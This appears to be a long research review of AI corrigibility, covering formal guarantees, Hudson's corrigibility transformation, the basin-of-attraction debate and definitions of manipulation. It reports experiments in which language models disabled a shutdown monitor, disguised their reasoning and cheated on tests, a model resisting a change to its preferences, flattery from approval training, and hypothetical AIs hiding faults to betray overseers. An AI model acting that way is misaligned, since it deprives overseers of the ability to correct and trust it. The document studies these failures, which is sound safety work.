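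Nayebi addresses gradual loss of control in a theorem about repeated rounds. He adds a meter that runs from 0, for full human control, to 1, for none, and each action raises it by an amount the designer has assigned to that action. To cover persuasion, the designer would have to know in advance how much each conversation weakens the overseer's judgment. The guarantee is also weak. If no other failure occurs, the probability that the meter ever passes a level λ within T rounds is at most e^(−λ²/(2T)), which is 99.6 percent for a level of 0.9 and 100 rounds.

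The theorem's conditions restrict it further. Let γ be the weight the AI gives to the next round relative to the present one, and M the sum of its weights on the five objectives, with the task's weight multiplied by the largest possible task reward. Three safety margins must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ). One of them is smaller than the weight on low impact, which is less than a quarter of M because M also includes three larger weights. So 2γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1/4, and γ less than 1/9. The theorem therefore applies only to an AI that gives little weight to anything after the present round, while influence on an overseer builds up over months or years.

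Nayebi also shows that a corrigible AI can do net harm. To prove that his AI benefits people in a single round, he has to assume, among other things, that the overseer is vigilant, meaning that she shuts the AI down whenever her information implies that its action would be worse than switching it off. This is a strong form of the competence condition. If the AI's influence gradually made her less vigilant, the guarantee of benefit would no longer apply, even if the AI still met all of its objectives.

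### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) starts with an AI that already has a goal and removes its reasons for resisting changes to that goal. It defines a goal as corrigible if the AI would act the same way if guaranteed that updates sent through designated channels would not change its goal. An AI with such a goal gains nothing by preventing updates.

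His method lets the AI refuse any update without penalty, then rewards it as if it had refused, whether or not it did. A small bonus for accepting gives the AI a reason to accept. The AI also considers only the reward for its present choice, so it has no reason to protect future rewards.

Hudson's main example is an AI that has to cross a grid to reach a target. The direct path may trigger a shutdown request, and a detour leads to a button that disables such requests. With invented numbers, the direct path might be worth 10 to the AI if it refuses requests and 6 if it accepts them, while the detour is worth 9 either way. If designers only forbid refusals, the AI will take the detour. Under Hudson's reward, the direct path is worth 10 and the detour 9 whether or not the AI accepts requests, and accepting them adds 0.1. The AI then does best by going straight to the target and accepting a shutdown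 request if one comes.

He proves that the transformed goal is corrigible in his sense and that, under certain conditions, it does not reduce performance before anyone requests an update. He also tested the idea by describing the transformed goal in the instructions of three language models. The models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat in their reasoning. When they knew how to disable the monitor, they did so 73 percent of the time under the ordinary goal and 1 percent under the transformed one. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17 percent to 0.1 percent. The transformed goal did not reduce the cheating itself, and the models still cheated on about 92 percent of the tasks.

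The transformation removes one important motive for manipulation. An AI that loses nothing by refusing an update has no reason to spend effort talking its overseer out of sending one. But Hudson notes that the method doesn't discourage the AI from preventing updates when it loses nothing by doing so, and he advises designers to make sure that interference always involves some loss for the AI. This is practical for a button or a cable but harder for an explanation, because a slanted explanation may take no more effort than a balanced one.

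The AI also keeps any reason to manipulate people that comes from its original task. Hudson mentions models that became too flattering because their developers had optimized them for users' approval. A transformed version of that goal would still favor flattery. The AI would stop if someone sent a correction, but the people it had flattered might be the least likely to send one. Hudson relies on the original goal to keep people informed enough to know when to ask for a shutdown. He also warns that an AI can prevent a shutdown as a side effect, and suggests combining his method with incentives for cautious behavior.

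### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) describes in ordinary language the character and priorities the company wants them to have. It asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, and this priority should not depend on Claude's other values or its own judgment in a particular case. Claude may disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not deceive or manipulate the people it answers to. Non-manipulation is an explicit instruction, as it was in 2015, and the document adds some guidance about what it means. Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's ability to reason. If it is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, it should take this as a sign that something has probably gone wrong.

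Anthropic also wants Claude to have good values of its own, a mixture of goals that CAST avoids. Harms argues that any specification or constitution that balances corrigibility against other goals is at risk, because an AI that pursues those goals will tend to find reasons to preserve them, which may weaken its corrigibility. Anthropic's answer is to make oversight a priority separate from Claude's other values, but a written priority helps only if training produces an AI that has it.

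The disclosure test resembles Christiano's questioning test, except that the AI puts the question to itself. It could catch hidden motives without a mathematical definition of manipulation, and it allows open argument and teaching. Dai's honest adviser would still pass, since it would be comfortable explaining what it was doing and why.

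## Objections that hold even if the overseer never changes

If nothing the AI did could change the overseer's mind, the AI in the earlier numerical model would end up at her position, because she corrects a fixed share of the remaining error at every step. But a real overseer can only correct errors she can see. Jeremy Gillen argued in December 2025 that she won't see the most dangerous ones in time to fix them.

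### A cargo ship tested on a lake

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Gillen compares AI developers to engineers building a new kind of cargo ship. They can test it as often as they like, but only on a lake, and they have to promise the customer that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Early versions leak or handle badly when loaded. The engineers soon fix these faults, and after that the ship passes every test, so they learn nothing more from the lake. The hard part is estimating how the ocean differs, for example how much stress the waves can cause and how quickly salt weakens the structure, and strengthening the ship accordingly.

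Gillen's equivalent of the storm is an AI that has helped run ten large research projects. By then it has designed improvements to itself, learned to avoid its common mistakes, and thought deeply about why it does what it does. Developers do most of their testing before any of this happens. He expects them to remove the faults that appear in testing and then run out of "fuel", by which he means problems they can observe and understand well enough to fix.

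He uses human psychology to suggest what might remain. People can have desires they have never noticed because they were never in a position to satisfy them. They can also have habits that please their parents and teachers until they examine those habits and decide they don't endorse them.

Gillen's most relevant example for Christiano's approval-directed agents is a person who seeks the approval of an imagined overseer. If the imagined overseer stays simple while he becomes more intelligent, he will easily win arguments against her. If he consults her only when he thinks she knows more than he does, he will eventually stop consulting her. If he imagines her in great detail, he will know her blind spots and can do things she would reject on reflection but won't notice. All of this could happen without any change in the real overseer. Gillen's point is that an agent with these flaws could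 pass the same tests as the agent Christiano intends, which has none of them.

A commenter objected that shipbuilders don't have to wait ten years to learn about rust. They can damage the paint on some bolted joints, corrode them in warm seawater for a month, and measure their remaining strength. The commenter expected AI safety to develop similar methods that would seem obvious in hindsight. The shipbuilders in Gillen's analogy can also test components separately, but he thinks large language models are a jumble of beliefs, goals and habits with no parts that developers could test separately. He would be more optimistic about a design that let developers identify an AI's beliefs and desires and verify that they had found the real ones.

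### Why the AI's help may not be enough

In Christiano's argument, the AI should help the overseer find its faults. If it wants to satisfy her now but would stop wanting to after enough thought, it ought to warn her and suggest a remedy. Gillen accepts that an AI might find some problems by introspection, but he thinks that for most of the important changes in conditions it is "in the same position as the AI researcher", guessing how it will behave in situations it has never met. To do much better, it would have to invent a kind of AI that engineers could understand, instead of making small adjustments to the methods that created it.

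Repairing the system is a separate difficulty. The easiest way to stop a machine-learning system from behaving badly is to train it on examples of the bad behavior. This stops the behavior, but the developers don't know whether they have removed its cause or only taught the system to pass their tests. In the second case, they have also lost the evidence that something was wrong.

Gillen expects this to happen even if developers can read an AI's reasoning. He predicts that they will see a worrying thought, retrain the AI until such thoughts become rare, and then give it more freedom. He doubts that slow, continuous testing would help much, because an AI with superhuman research ability could probably recognize a test of its corrigibility and pass it.

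Correction can also fail without any deception. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) uses the term "structural incorrigibility" for a system that modifies itself until it can no longer learn from human correction. The paper distinguishes corrections that change a system's general behavior from those that only patch it locally. It proposes protecting some of the system's capacity to adapt to later corrections. This would help an AI use good feedback, but the overseer would still have to know what feedback to give.

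Gillen concludes that developing AI by this kind of trial and error is "near guaranteed to fail". He reached this estimate by imagining AI designs in detail and listing flaws that every available test would miss and that would cause trouble later. He admits that the exercise might exaggerate the risk, because it rewards people for inventing implausible flaws. But he thinks that people who focus on how a design is meant to work will miss real ones. Others can't easily check his estimate, but his more modest claim, that success on the lake leaves much unknown about the ocean, doesn't depend on it.

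### Harms and Herd change their minds

Max Harms and Seth Herd had both relied on some version of the basin argument, and both became more pessimistic after talking to Gillen. When Harms withdrew his formula for power in 2025, he also wrote that the basin metaphor makes his plan look easier than it is. He still thinks that a near miss is easier to recover from if developers aim for corrigibility than if they aim for human values.

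Harms first concedes that a small change to an AI's design might greatly alter its corrigibility, and that a small gain in corrigibility might require a very different design. In the image of a ball rolling into a basin, two AI systems are close together if they are about equally corrigible, but engineers work by changing parameters and replacing parts. Harms imagines a case in which neural networks can come close to perfect corrigibility but never reach it. Developers would then have to switch to another architecture and build an almost entirely new mind. He thinks changes this large could easily knock an AI out of the basin.

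If he is right, all three of Christiano's premises could be true and the conclusion could still be false. The AI and its overseer would both want a better AI, but no series of small, safe changes would lead to one.

Harms also concedes that the feedback will probably disappear long before anyone has a robustly corrigible AI. He compares the situation to repairing an engine that makes a grinding noise. A mechanic who replaces parts until the noise stops can't be sure the fault is gone, but he can run the engine to find out. A real trial of a very powerful AI could be an irreversible catastrophe, so developers would need a theory of what to look for before running one. Harms thinks trial and error could work with such a theory, but sees very little hope for it at present.

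Herd had claimed that AI that follows instructions has a basin of attraction, but he commented on Gillen's post that "there really isn't much of a basin". He still expects an AI of roughly human ability to be helpful while it believes it is aligned. But if it realizes that it isn't, or meets very unfamiliar conditions, he expects it to turn against its developers as completely as it had supported them. He stresses that he is very uncertain, and thinks fairly small changes to alignment methods might be enough to prevent this.

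### Whether an AI could raise the alarm halfway

Another commenter thought Gillen had overlooked a middle stage. Before conditions change, the AI can only speculate about its future faults, and afterwards it may no longer want to fix them. But in between, it might start to notice them while it is still willing to report them.

Gillen agreed that this was possible, but thought most of his examples were more abrupt. People who notice that they don't endorse a habit usually notice all at once. He made an exception for an AI that gradually realizes how little its overseer knows, since the AI might have time to tell her.

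The commenter replied that people often take a long time to give up a habit they no longer endorse, and that people who lose their religious faith often lose it in stages. In this comparison, the developers are like a pastor who can win a believer back if he hears about each doubt early enough. Gillen thought the comparison was decent and that the pastor might sometimes succeed. But he added that doubts can build up unacknowledged until there is a crisis, and that a dangerous AI would have far more ways to change itself than a person does. He concluded that there are many ways for an AI to go from speculating about a fault to being controlled by it, and that most of them are hard to catch, but he didn't claim a strict dilemma.

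The disagreement is therefore partly about how often faults develop slowly and the AI reports them. If most do, the basin could do much of what Christiano claimed. But a single missed fault might still lead to disaster if it made the AI hide all the others.

The same commenter asked whether Gillen was assuming that the AI had no truly corrigible motive to begin with. Gillen said this was closer to a conclusion than a premise. Many different motives would produce the same behavior in training, so he thinks developers are unlikely to start with the right one or to remove every kind of flaw through later repairs.

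### Deference as an unnatural way to think

Eliezer Yudkowsky has another reason to expect an AI to learn the wrong motive. He thinks corrigibility probably has a fairly simple core, simpler than human values as a whole. But he thinks an AI is unlikely to learn that core from examples labeled by people, because deference is "an unusually anti-natural shape for cognition".

In material reproduced in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, MIRI argues that developers train a capable AI to find strategies they hadn't thought of and to get around obstacles, and that any attempt to correct the AI is an obstacle to whatever it is doing. Developers therefore have to teach it an exception to its usual way of solving problems. MIRI expects the AI to learn a fragile imitation of that exception, which would fail as the AI became more capable.

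Christiano replied that his approach doesn't rely on corrigibility learned in one situation carrying over to another. He wants to know how much bigger a model must be to behave corrigibly on every input as well as do its job. He would check the model's behavior with adversarial training, and hopes to give whoever searches for failures advantages that the AI's later users won't have, such as the ability to set the model's internal state directly.

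Someone else in that discussion imagined an AI that spends 99 percent of its thinking on behaving corrigibly and a well-hidden 1 percent on working out when it could safely betray its overseer. This person suspected that the broad basin contains AIs that only seem corrigible. Christiano answered that an AI waiting to betray its overseer isn't in his basin at all. His answer preserves the basin argument but makes it less useful, because developers must know their AI is inside the basin before they can rely on its help, and an AI outside it could behave the same way.

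*Simplifying Corrigibility* responds to the objection that corrigibility is anti-natural by reducing it to a bare minimum and arguing that a version of this minimum is not anti-natural. Such a version could make an AI easier to stop or change. But the basin argument needs an AI that actively helps to find its own faults, so a minimum without this feature would do little to support the argument.

Experiments have not settled whether greater intelligence makes models less deferential. MIRI cites a 2024 result in which the language model Claude 3 Opus resisted a change to its preferences. A critic of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* pointed to follow-up work in which models of about equal ability did not resist, which suggests that intelligence alone did not cause the resistance. Another commenter answered that advanced models often recognize an artificial test, so their behavior in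 one is weak evidence of how they would act in a real situation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) presents Christiano's basin as a serious possibility because training that rewards deference might make corrigibility stable, but it finds no result that decides the question.

In June 2026, a critic who opposed corrigibility altogether suggested that training for it might do harm. Models learn human reactions from human writing, and a person whose parents fitted him with a kill switch probably wouldn't conclude that they deserved his obedience. Training an AI to be corrigible might therefore teach it to be "the kind of thing for which corrigibility would be necessary". The critic was unsure of the argument and offered no experimental evidence. If the argument is right, a failed attempt at corrigibility could leave developers further from the basin than before.

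The critic also feared that whoever gained control of a corrigible AI could use it to rule the world. One reply was that corrigibility is meant for prototypes used by experts, who need to be able to switch off a faulty prototype even when it wrongly predicts that this will cause a disaster.

### Goals that change as the AI thinks

An AI that starts with the right motive might not keep it. In 2020 Steven Byrnes imagined a corrigible AI that tends to adopt its supervisor's attitudes toward other people. It reads more psychology, realizes how much the supervisor loves her best friend, and comes to care about the friend too. Then it considers that the supervisor might someday try to hurt the friend, and it resolves to help the supervisor with everything except that. The exception will probably never matter, but the AI is no longer corrigible and would resist an attempt to remove the exception,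 even though the supervisor hasn't changed.

Byrnes thought such changes were likely because a mind can change in many ways, and for corrigibility to be stable, something has to correct all of them. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of change, and for each kind there is a 99.9 percent chance that the AI would correct it. If these chances are independent, the probability that it would correct all of them is only about 37 percent. If a single mechanism handles every kind of change, the probability could still be 99.9 percent.

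One reply was that the same reasoning would prove that valleys don't exist, since the ground must rise in infinitely many directions from the lowest point. Valleys are common because the same geological processes shape all of those directions. Likewise, the changes an AI is likely to undergo may fall within relatively few dimensions, and corrigibility only has to be stable along those. Byrnes doubted that the dimensions were so few, because every insight an AI might have could change it in a different way.

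Rohin Shah replied that arguments from the number of dimensions don't apply to changes an intelligent agent chooses for itself. There are far more ways to break a glass than to use one properly, but most glasses in a house are intact because the people who live there don't want to break them. An AI that wants to stay corrigible would take similar care with its own mind.

This is a good answer for changes the AI can foresee, but Byrnes argued that nobody knows how a thought will affect them until they have had it, and by then they may not want to go back. He suggested that an unchanging subsystem, or a preserved earlier version of the AI, could review later changes and reverse harmful ones. Shah saw unstable goals as a general failure of ability, which he expects to become less common as AI improves. Byrnes agreed that the problem isn't specific to corrigibility, but said that what matters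 is whether an AI learns to keep its goals stable before it becomes dangerous.

### A good learner with a poor teacher

Another commenter on Gillen's post, who had earlier argued that alignment has its own basin of attraction, thought that a capable AI would not stop being corrigible, because a good Bayesian reasoner, one that revises its beliefs in proportion to the evidence, should always be open to correction. Even if it were almost certain about what people want, it should start looking for another explanation if it saw evidence that would be a one-in-a-billion coincidence on its current view.

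The commenter also claimed, mistakenly, that such a reasoner's confidence is as likely to fall as to rise at the next update. The rule is only that the expected change is zero. An AI that is 99 percent sure of something might have a 98 percent chance of becoming slightly surer and a 2 percent chance of falling to about 50 percent. It could follow the rule and still expect most corrections to leave its opinion unchanged.

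Gillen answered that an AI of this kind behaves corrigibly for a while, but the mechanism isn't corrigible, because the AI stops accepting correction after enough updates. He was referring to the problem of fully updated deference. If an AI defers to its overseer only because she knows something about its goal that it doesn't, it can do better by learning everything she could tell it. After that, it has no reason to let her correct it or shut it down.

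*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that is unsure of people's favorite color but certain that it should fill the universe with paperclips of that color. This example is much like the 2015 paper's agent that compares opiates with stimulants.

The commenter knew about the problem and thought it demanded the impossible. In the commenter's view, a rational agent would eventually conclude that people who kept changing their minds were confused, and an AI that understood human values as well as people do would not need to defer to them. This argument is reasonable if the AI is learning what people value, but it doesn't help if the AI is learning something slightly different.

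Christiano's act-based agent largely avoids the problem, because it stops when its overseer wants it to stop, whether or not she knows more than it does. But it still learns what she wants partly from her corrections, and she can't correct a fault she doesn't see. If she approves of a flawed AI because she missed the flaw, even an ideal Bayesian will count her approval as evidence that nothing is wrong. If her judgment never changes, she will make the same mistake every time, so the AI won't see any inconsistency in her answers that might have made it suspect a mistake.

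## Whether manipulation can be defined without knowing the overseer's true values

Christiano expects an AI to avoid manipulating its overseer because she would object, while Harms and others try to write the prohibition into the AI's goal. Either way, the AI has to distinguish manipulation from teaching and advice. Both approaches might work if it can do so without knowing what the overseer truly values. Otherwise, designers who turned to corrigibility because they couldn't specify human values will have to specify them anyway.

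### What a loyal valet should do

Armstrong concluded in 2018 that an AI can't define manipulation without knowing the overseer's true values, except in a few simple cases. The example of a billionaire writing his will starts out as one of these cases, because his valet can bring him a representative set of photographs from the family albums. The valet does even better if he first asks what the billionaire is looking for, because he can then pick relevant photographs.

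Now suppose the billionaire says he cares only about whether his grandnephews are kind and considerate, but the valet knows that he also likes flattery. The billionaire would admit this with some gentle coaxing, and the valet could then openly choose photographs that show both. Armstrong asks whether the valet should coax him, and whether the valet should select for flattery anyway if the coaxing fails. He also asks what the valet should do if only manipulative conversational techniques would get the billionaire to admit it.

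An act-based agent would probably follow the billionaire's stated criteria, since he would be annoyed to learn that his valet was selecting for flattery. But he would be annoyed partly because he has a false picture of himself, and a will based on kindness alone may not be the one he would have written after going through the albums on his own. Neither selection is neutral, because the valet has to decide whether the billionaire's stated criteria or his actual reactions better reflect what he wants.

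The valet faces a similar choice between versions of one man when the senile billionaire misremembers what he was like in his prime. The valet also faces it with a billionaire of sound mind who has severe mood swings, but in that case he can't appeal to an earlier, better self.

Teaching the billionaire what makes a charity good is even harder for the valet. In the first example, a fair selection of photographs could represent the family. But the billionaire's values don't yet favor any particular criteria for charities, so it is unclear what a fair selection of arguments would represent.

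Armstrong finds incorrigible behavior easier to define than corrigible behavior. Trickery, threats, emotional abuse and slanted information are clearly bad, and he thinks an AI could learn from examples to avoid them. But an AI that could talk anyone into anything in an hour of pleasant conversation wouldn't need them. He concludes that the definition has to compare the outcome, meaning what the AI has led the person to do, believe or value, with an idealized version of it. Finding that idealized version is the problem of working out human values.

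He allows two shortcuts. The AI might aim for a range of acceptable outcomes, or it might know how a person's values should depend on a fact without knowing the fact, much as one could know that someone should value whatever is in a locked safe without knowing what is inside. He thinks the AI would still have to do almost all the work of learning the person's values. Designers could then have it pursue those values directly, and corrigibility would add little.

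This last step assumes that the AI has worked out the values correctly. Christiano wants corrigibility mainly for cases in which it hasn't, when an overseer who can still correct the AI is very useful. But Armstrong's argument also casts doubt on that protection. If an AI uses its own estimate of her values to distinguish advice from manipulation, and the estimate is wrong, it will classify persuasion toward the wrong values as good advice. It could then talk her out of the objection that would have exposed the error.

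Armstrong does think weaker versions of corrigibility can help. Designers could make an AI indifferent to some of the results it might get by manipulation, train it to give accurate and informative answers, or have other AI systems look for unpleasant facts it has left out about a plan. He says such measures can at best turn the AI's manipulation of a person into a random walk, which would still be a large improvement on steady pushes in one direction. He would use them as "training wheels" for AI advisers that help people develop a better account of their values.

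### Goals that are still unsettled

Eight years later, Byrnes reached a similar conclusion from the way people think about choice. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, published in May 2026, he observes that most proposals for safe AI involve helping people achieve their goals. But those goals are under-determined (nothing about a person yet fully settles them), and they change in response to what the person hears. He finds it very hard to draw a principled line between changing them in a good way (counsel) and changing them in a bad way (manipulation).

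Byrnes thinks the everyday concept of manipulation belongs to a worldview in which a person's will has no earlier causes. If Bob deceives Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the event back to Bob's will and say that Bob manipulated Ahmed. In reality, Ahmed's choices always have earlier causes, including his upbringing, his surroundings and the hormones released by his empty stomach. People also tend to call the same kind of influence "counsel" if they approve of it and "manipulation" if they don't.

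Byrnes expects the concept of manipulation to become less useful to an AI as the AI gets better at predicting people. A system that understood exactly how circumstances produce a person's deepest wishes would have trouble telling which of those wishes were really the person's own. Humans who become skilled at influencing others usually regard what they do as inspiration or leadership, which isn't reassuring. Byrnes worries that an AI that had some large goal of its own, but also wanted not to manipulate anyone, would slowly shift people's norms toward that goal and consider this helpful advice.

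Byrnes points out that everyday ideas about physics are partly wrong, but many correspond to concepts that physicists can define rigorously. He therefore searched the alignment literature for a rigorous counterpart to the everyday idea of manipulation, but found none that he could use.

One candidate was Demski's "Vingean agency", which identifies an agent as something whose results are easier to predict than its actions. For example, a novice may be unable to guess a chess grandmaster's next move but still be sure that she will win. But a person whom an AI had brainwashed into wanting paperclips would still be an agent in this sense if he devised a clever plan to make them.

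Another idea was that an AI would learn to protect itself from manipulation and then protect people in the same way. Byrnes replies that an AI that wants paperclips resists changes to that goal only because they would lead to fewer paperclips. It isn't trying to find out what it wants, so its experience would teach it little about protecting someone who is trying to find out what they want.

A commenter on the same post argued indirectly that a natural definition exists. A general problem-solver probably works by dividing problems into smaller ones. If the parts working on these smaller problems could overwrite one another's goals whenever that helped, the whole system would fail at anything complicated. Any powerful intelligence must therefore have some way for its parts to cooperate without manipulating each other, and designers might be able to apply it to the relationship between an AI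 and a person. The commenter admitted that this argument doesn't show what that way is.

Byrnes answered that the human mind doesn't have separate parts of this kind. Someone drying a sweater before going out keeps in the back of her mind that she wants to look nice, so she doesn't ruin the sweater in a hot dryer. Even if Byrnes is wrong about the mind, a method that protects settled goals might not apply to the billionaire, who has asked for help forming his goals.

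Another commenter proposed an evolutionary definition, in which persuasion is counsel if it benefits the person persuaded and manipulation if it harms him and benefits the persuader. "Benefit" here means reproductive success. Advising the billionaire to give to any charity would then be hard to count as counsel, since his genes would do better if he left the money to his grandnephews. If "benefit" instead means what is truly good for him, the AI again needs to know his values.

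Byrnes presents his conclusion as a current guess. He wants a goal he could build into an AI with motivations loosely based on the human brain, and he declines to comment on language models. His standard is also demanding, because he wants a concept that would still hold up if an AI discovered that its picture of the world was wrong. A rougher definition might be good enough for a weaker AI, and there are at least three candidates.

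### Judging the means

The simplest rule is based on how the AI influences someone. One commenter offered a definition that doesn't refer to free will: an AI deceives a person if it tells her falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give her false beliefs, and she then acts on them in a way that serves the AI's preferences. To apply this definition, an AI needs to know which statements are true, what she will believe after hearing them, and what it wants itself, but not what she ought to value.

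In the charity example, this rule would stop the AI from inventing figures about a charity's administrative costs. It would also rule out some selective uses of true figures if the AI preferred a certain charity and expected the omissions to mislead the billionaire. But the AI could still choose whether to begin with administrative costs or with a starving child, and either lesson could be accurate. The word "partial" is also a problem, because every lesson leaves something out. To decide whether an omission matters, the AI has to know what is relevant to the billionaire's decision, which depends partly on what he cares about.

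Under a stricter version of the rule, the AI's aims also matter. Christiano's questioning test and Shah's appeal to motives are both examples. Byrnes considers an AI that provides information without caring what the person ends up wanting. He thinks this fits people's intuitions about manipulation well, since the AI would not have chosen the information to change the person in a particular direction. Such an AI would teach the billionaire about charities and have no preference about where his money went.

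He rejects the idea because he thinks the most important use of advanced AI will be to discover unfamiliar truths, especially about AI safety, and explain them to people. A good explainer notices where the listener is confused and keeps trying until she understands. An AI that didn't care what she believed afterwards would explain badly. Changing someone's beliefs also often changes what she wants.

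A commenter suggested separating understanding from agreement. The AI would try hard to make the overseer understand an argument, but wouldn't try to change her mind if she understood it and still rejected the conclusion. In the billionaire's case, the AI would make sure he knew what a low administrative budget does and doesn't show about a charity, then let him decide how much it mattered.

This seems to be the most promising version of the means test, because it limits the AI's aims without requiring it to know the right answer. Teachers and doctors work under similar rules. But it doesn't specify which arguments the AI should teach, and it wouldn't stop Dai's honest adviser, who could aim only for understanding and still explain his favorite arguments best. Another commenter noted that a sincere conspiracy theorist also tries to clear up other people's confusion and can't tell that he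 is the confused one.

Another suggestion was to let the AI influence people's beliefs about the questions they ask it, but not plan around what they will do with those beliefs. If it was helping developers write rules for its successors and thought a rule might turn out badly, it could leave them a note explaining its concern. It should not frame the whole discussion to lead them to a different rule. This would forbid hidden steering that a ban on lying would miss, but it works only if someone can detect the steering.

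### Comparing with a world without the AI

A second approach looks at results, and asks whether the AI leaves people less able to get what they want. Harms's minute-long freeze is one such comparison. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, proposed another in 2020, which he calls non-obstruction. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals S if, for every goal P in S,

V(P, on) ≥ V(P, off).

V(P, on) is how well things would turn out, judged by P, if the person had goal P and the AI were on. V(P, off) is the same with the AI off. In both cases, the person follows the plan she would actually follow if P were her goal. Turning on the AI must not make her worse off for any goal in the set.

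This test covers many cases of manipulation without defining it. Turner imagines asking an AI for help buying shoes and ending up with blue ones, whatever his taste was before. The AI has obstructed nearly every preference he might have had. Designers wouldn't need to know which preference was really his, because the test applies to all of them.

To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose the billionaire has one of three goals, and we score his donation from 0 to 100 by how well it serves that goal. Without an AI, he donates badly whichever goal he has.

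| | Goal: cure disease | Goal: protect animals | Goal: help his hometown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| AI that talks everyone into curing disease | 90 | 2 | 2 |
| AI that helps with each goal equally | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| AI that strongly favors curing disease | 90 | 12 | 11 |

The first AI fails the test and the second passes, as they should. The third also passes because he would have done so badly alone, even though it does far more for one goal than for the others. Non-obstruction is a minimum standard, and it is easier to meet when people are less competent without AI.

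The test assumes that a person has a definite goal and that her behavior depends on it. Turner admits that the first assumption is unrealistic. He offers the framework as a way to analyze AI systems and doesn't claim that anyone could compute these values for a real person. The second assumption lets an AI do well on many goals at once, since it can respond to what each person does. For example, someone who wants to protect animals will ask different questions from someone who wants to help his hometown.

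Neither assumption fits the billionaire in Armstrong's example. He doesn't know which of the three goals is his, so he would ask the same questions and respond to a lesson in the same way whichever it was. Suppose he would have given to his hometown without the AI, but gives to medical research after the lesson. The AI has then obstructed the hometown goal. Unless the AI can make his money achieve much more, it can avoid obstructing any of the three goals only by leading him to the donation he would have made anyway, so it can't teach him much.

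Designers could leave the hometown goal out of the set on the grounds that he wouldn't want it once he understood charity better, but they would then have to know what he would want. If he does start with a definite goal, the test has the opposite problem. It judges the result by that goal, so it counts any change of mind as a loss, even one he asked for and would welcome.

Turner largely accepts Armstrong's point. To avoid obstructing a person's pursuit of a given goal, an AI has to know which kinds of persuasion would help her and which would exploit her. He thinks designers might still be able to build AI that has little incentive to manipulate people, or whose manipulation would do little harm.

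Harms offered a different way to keep a baseline from forbidding all teaching. Byrnes had complained that even simple facts change what people want, so a penalty for changing their values would stop an AI from telling them anything. Harms replied that his penalty applies to terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake, and not to plans. An AI may tell him that a store is closed, though this changes his plan to go there, but it shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. He still worries that an AI could distort his values by telling him one fact after another.

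Byrnes conceded that he may have overstated the problem, though he still had no idea how to build this distinction into the kind of AI he studies. In the charity example, the distinction would allow the AI to report that a charity had closed or that its program had failed. But suppose the billionaire first cares about low administrative costs, and the AI persuades him to look at lives saved instead. The AI has corrected his plan if he wanted low costs only because he thought they helped more people, but it has changed his values if he hates waste for its own sake. He may never have asked himself why he wanted low costs, and if the AI asks him, the question itself might determine his answer.

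### What the person would endorse on reflection

The third approach compares the person with an improved version of herself. In the simplest form, which Byrnes describes, an AI gives good counsel if it moves her toward the conclusions she would reach with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking, and manipulates her if it moves her away from them. He thinks the idea deserves consideration but doubts that reflection has a well-defined result, because someone with unlimited time might go mad and many people might never arrive at true beliefs. He also suspects that an AI with this goal would not be corrigible today, and that the goal is closer to learning a person's values than to defining manipulation.

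This is Armstrong's outcome test with the idealized version specified, and his objection applies to it too. An AI that knew which charity the billionaire would choose after unlimited reflection would have little reason to teach him anything, since it could just tell him the answer.

Abram Demski tries to judge the thinking instead of its conclusion. In *Legitimate Deliberation*, published in November 2025, he starts with the idea of endorsing someone else's opinion. Alice endorses Bob's opinion about a claim x if

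P_Alice(x | P_Bob(x) = p) = p,

which means that if she learned that Bob gave x a probability of p, she would expect to adopt that probability herself. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that rational people should endorse their own future opinions in this way. There are obvious exceptions. You shouldn't defer to what you will believe in a year about what you had for lunch yesterday, or to what you will think when you are drunk.

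An AI that tried to maximize people's endorsement would probably find a way to exploit their standards for giving it. Demski therefore uses "legitimacy" for the ideal those standards are meant to capture, the kind of reasoning that people ought to endorse. In the discussion of Byrnes's post, he wrote that many people avoid heroin, although they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't consider the drug a legitimate way to change their minds. He thinks they would avoid a manipulative AI for the same reason.

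Demski applies this to an AI that learns from human feedback. Suppose the AI fully endorses its own future beliefs, including any that people will train into it. If it predicts on Tuesday that people will say on Wednesday that it should have shut down the day before, it shuts down on Tuesday. This is a useful kind of corrigibility, and he compares it to a phone call from the future. But if the AI can manipulate people into approving of the manipulation, it will predict that approval too and treat it as a good reason to go ahead.

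He proposes that the AI trust future feedback only when it would come about legitimately. If a plan would get approval by manipulating people or by seizing control of the feedback system, the AI would give that approval no weight. In the charity example, the AI might predict that the billionaire would thank it after an evening of heartbreaking films, and after a month of hearing the best case for several charities. It would be guided only by the second prediction. The billionaire could change his mind completely during that month, so the rule permits much more teaching than Harms's penalty or Turner's test.

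The AI then needs to know what legitimacy is. Demski thinks it may be as complex as human values. He lists dozens of features that could count toward it, including whether the reasoning survives attempts to disprove it, whether its author was aiming at a particular conclusion, and whether an equally good argument exists for the opposite view. One question he leaves open is what counts as manipulating a human. An AI following his proposal would therefore still need to recognize manipulation, but it would have many other signs to use when it is unclear whether something is manipulation.

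He expects AI systems and people to improve their understanding of legitimacy together, and says this would need a basin argument much like Christiano's, in which errors are the kind that the process corrects. He also says that a system which ruled out many methods of manipulating people, but missed some, could easily be catastrophic. The argument would therefore need a measure of error under which small errors can't do great harm, and he doesn't have one yet. Dai's honest adviser shows why this is difficult. A bias in the adviser's understanding of moral philosophy would probably also affect its idea of a legitimate argument, so it would consider its own lecture legitimate.

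A commenter on *Legitimate Deliberation* raised the more basic objection that views about legitimacy are themselves meta-preferences. People hold conflicting ones, and an AI that started from slightly different versions could reach very different endpoints. The commenter advised using people's current standards to settle the conflicts among those standards, one reasonable step at a time, without expecting a guarantee. That may be the best available option, but it is hard to call this process a basin if it has many possible endpoints.

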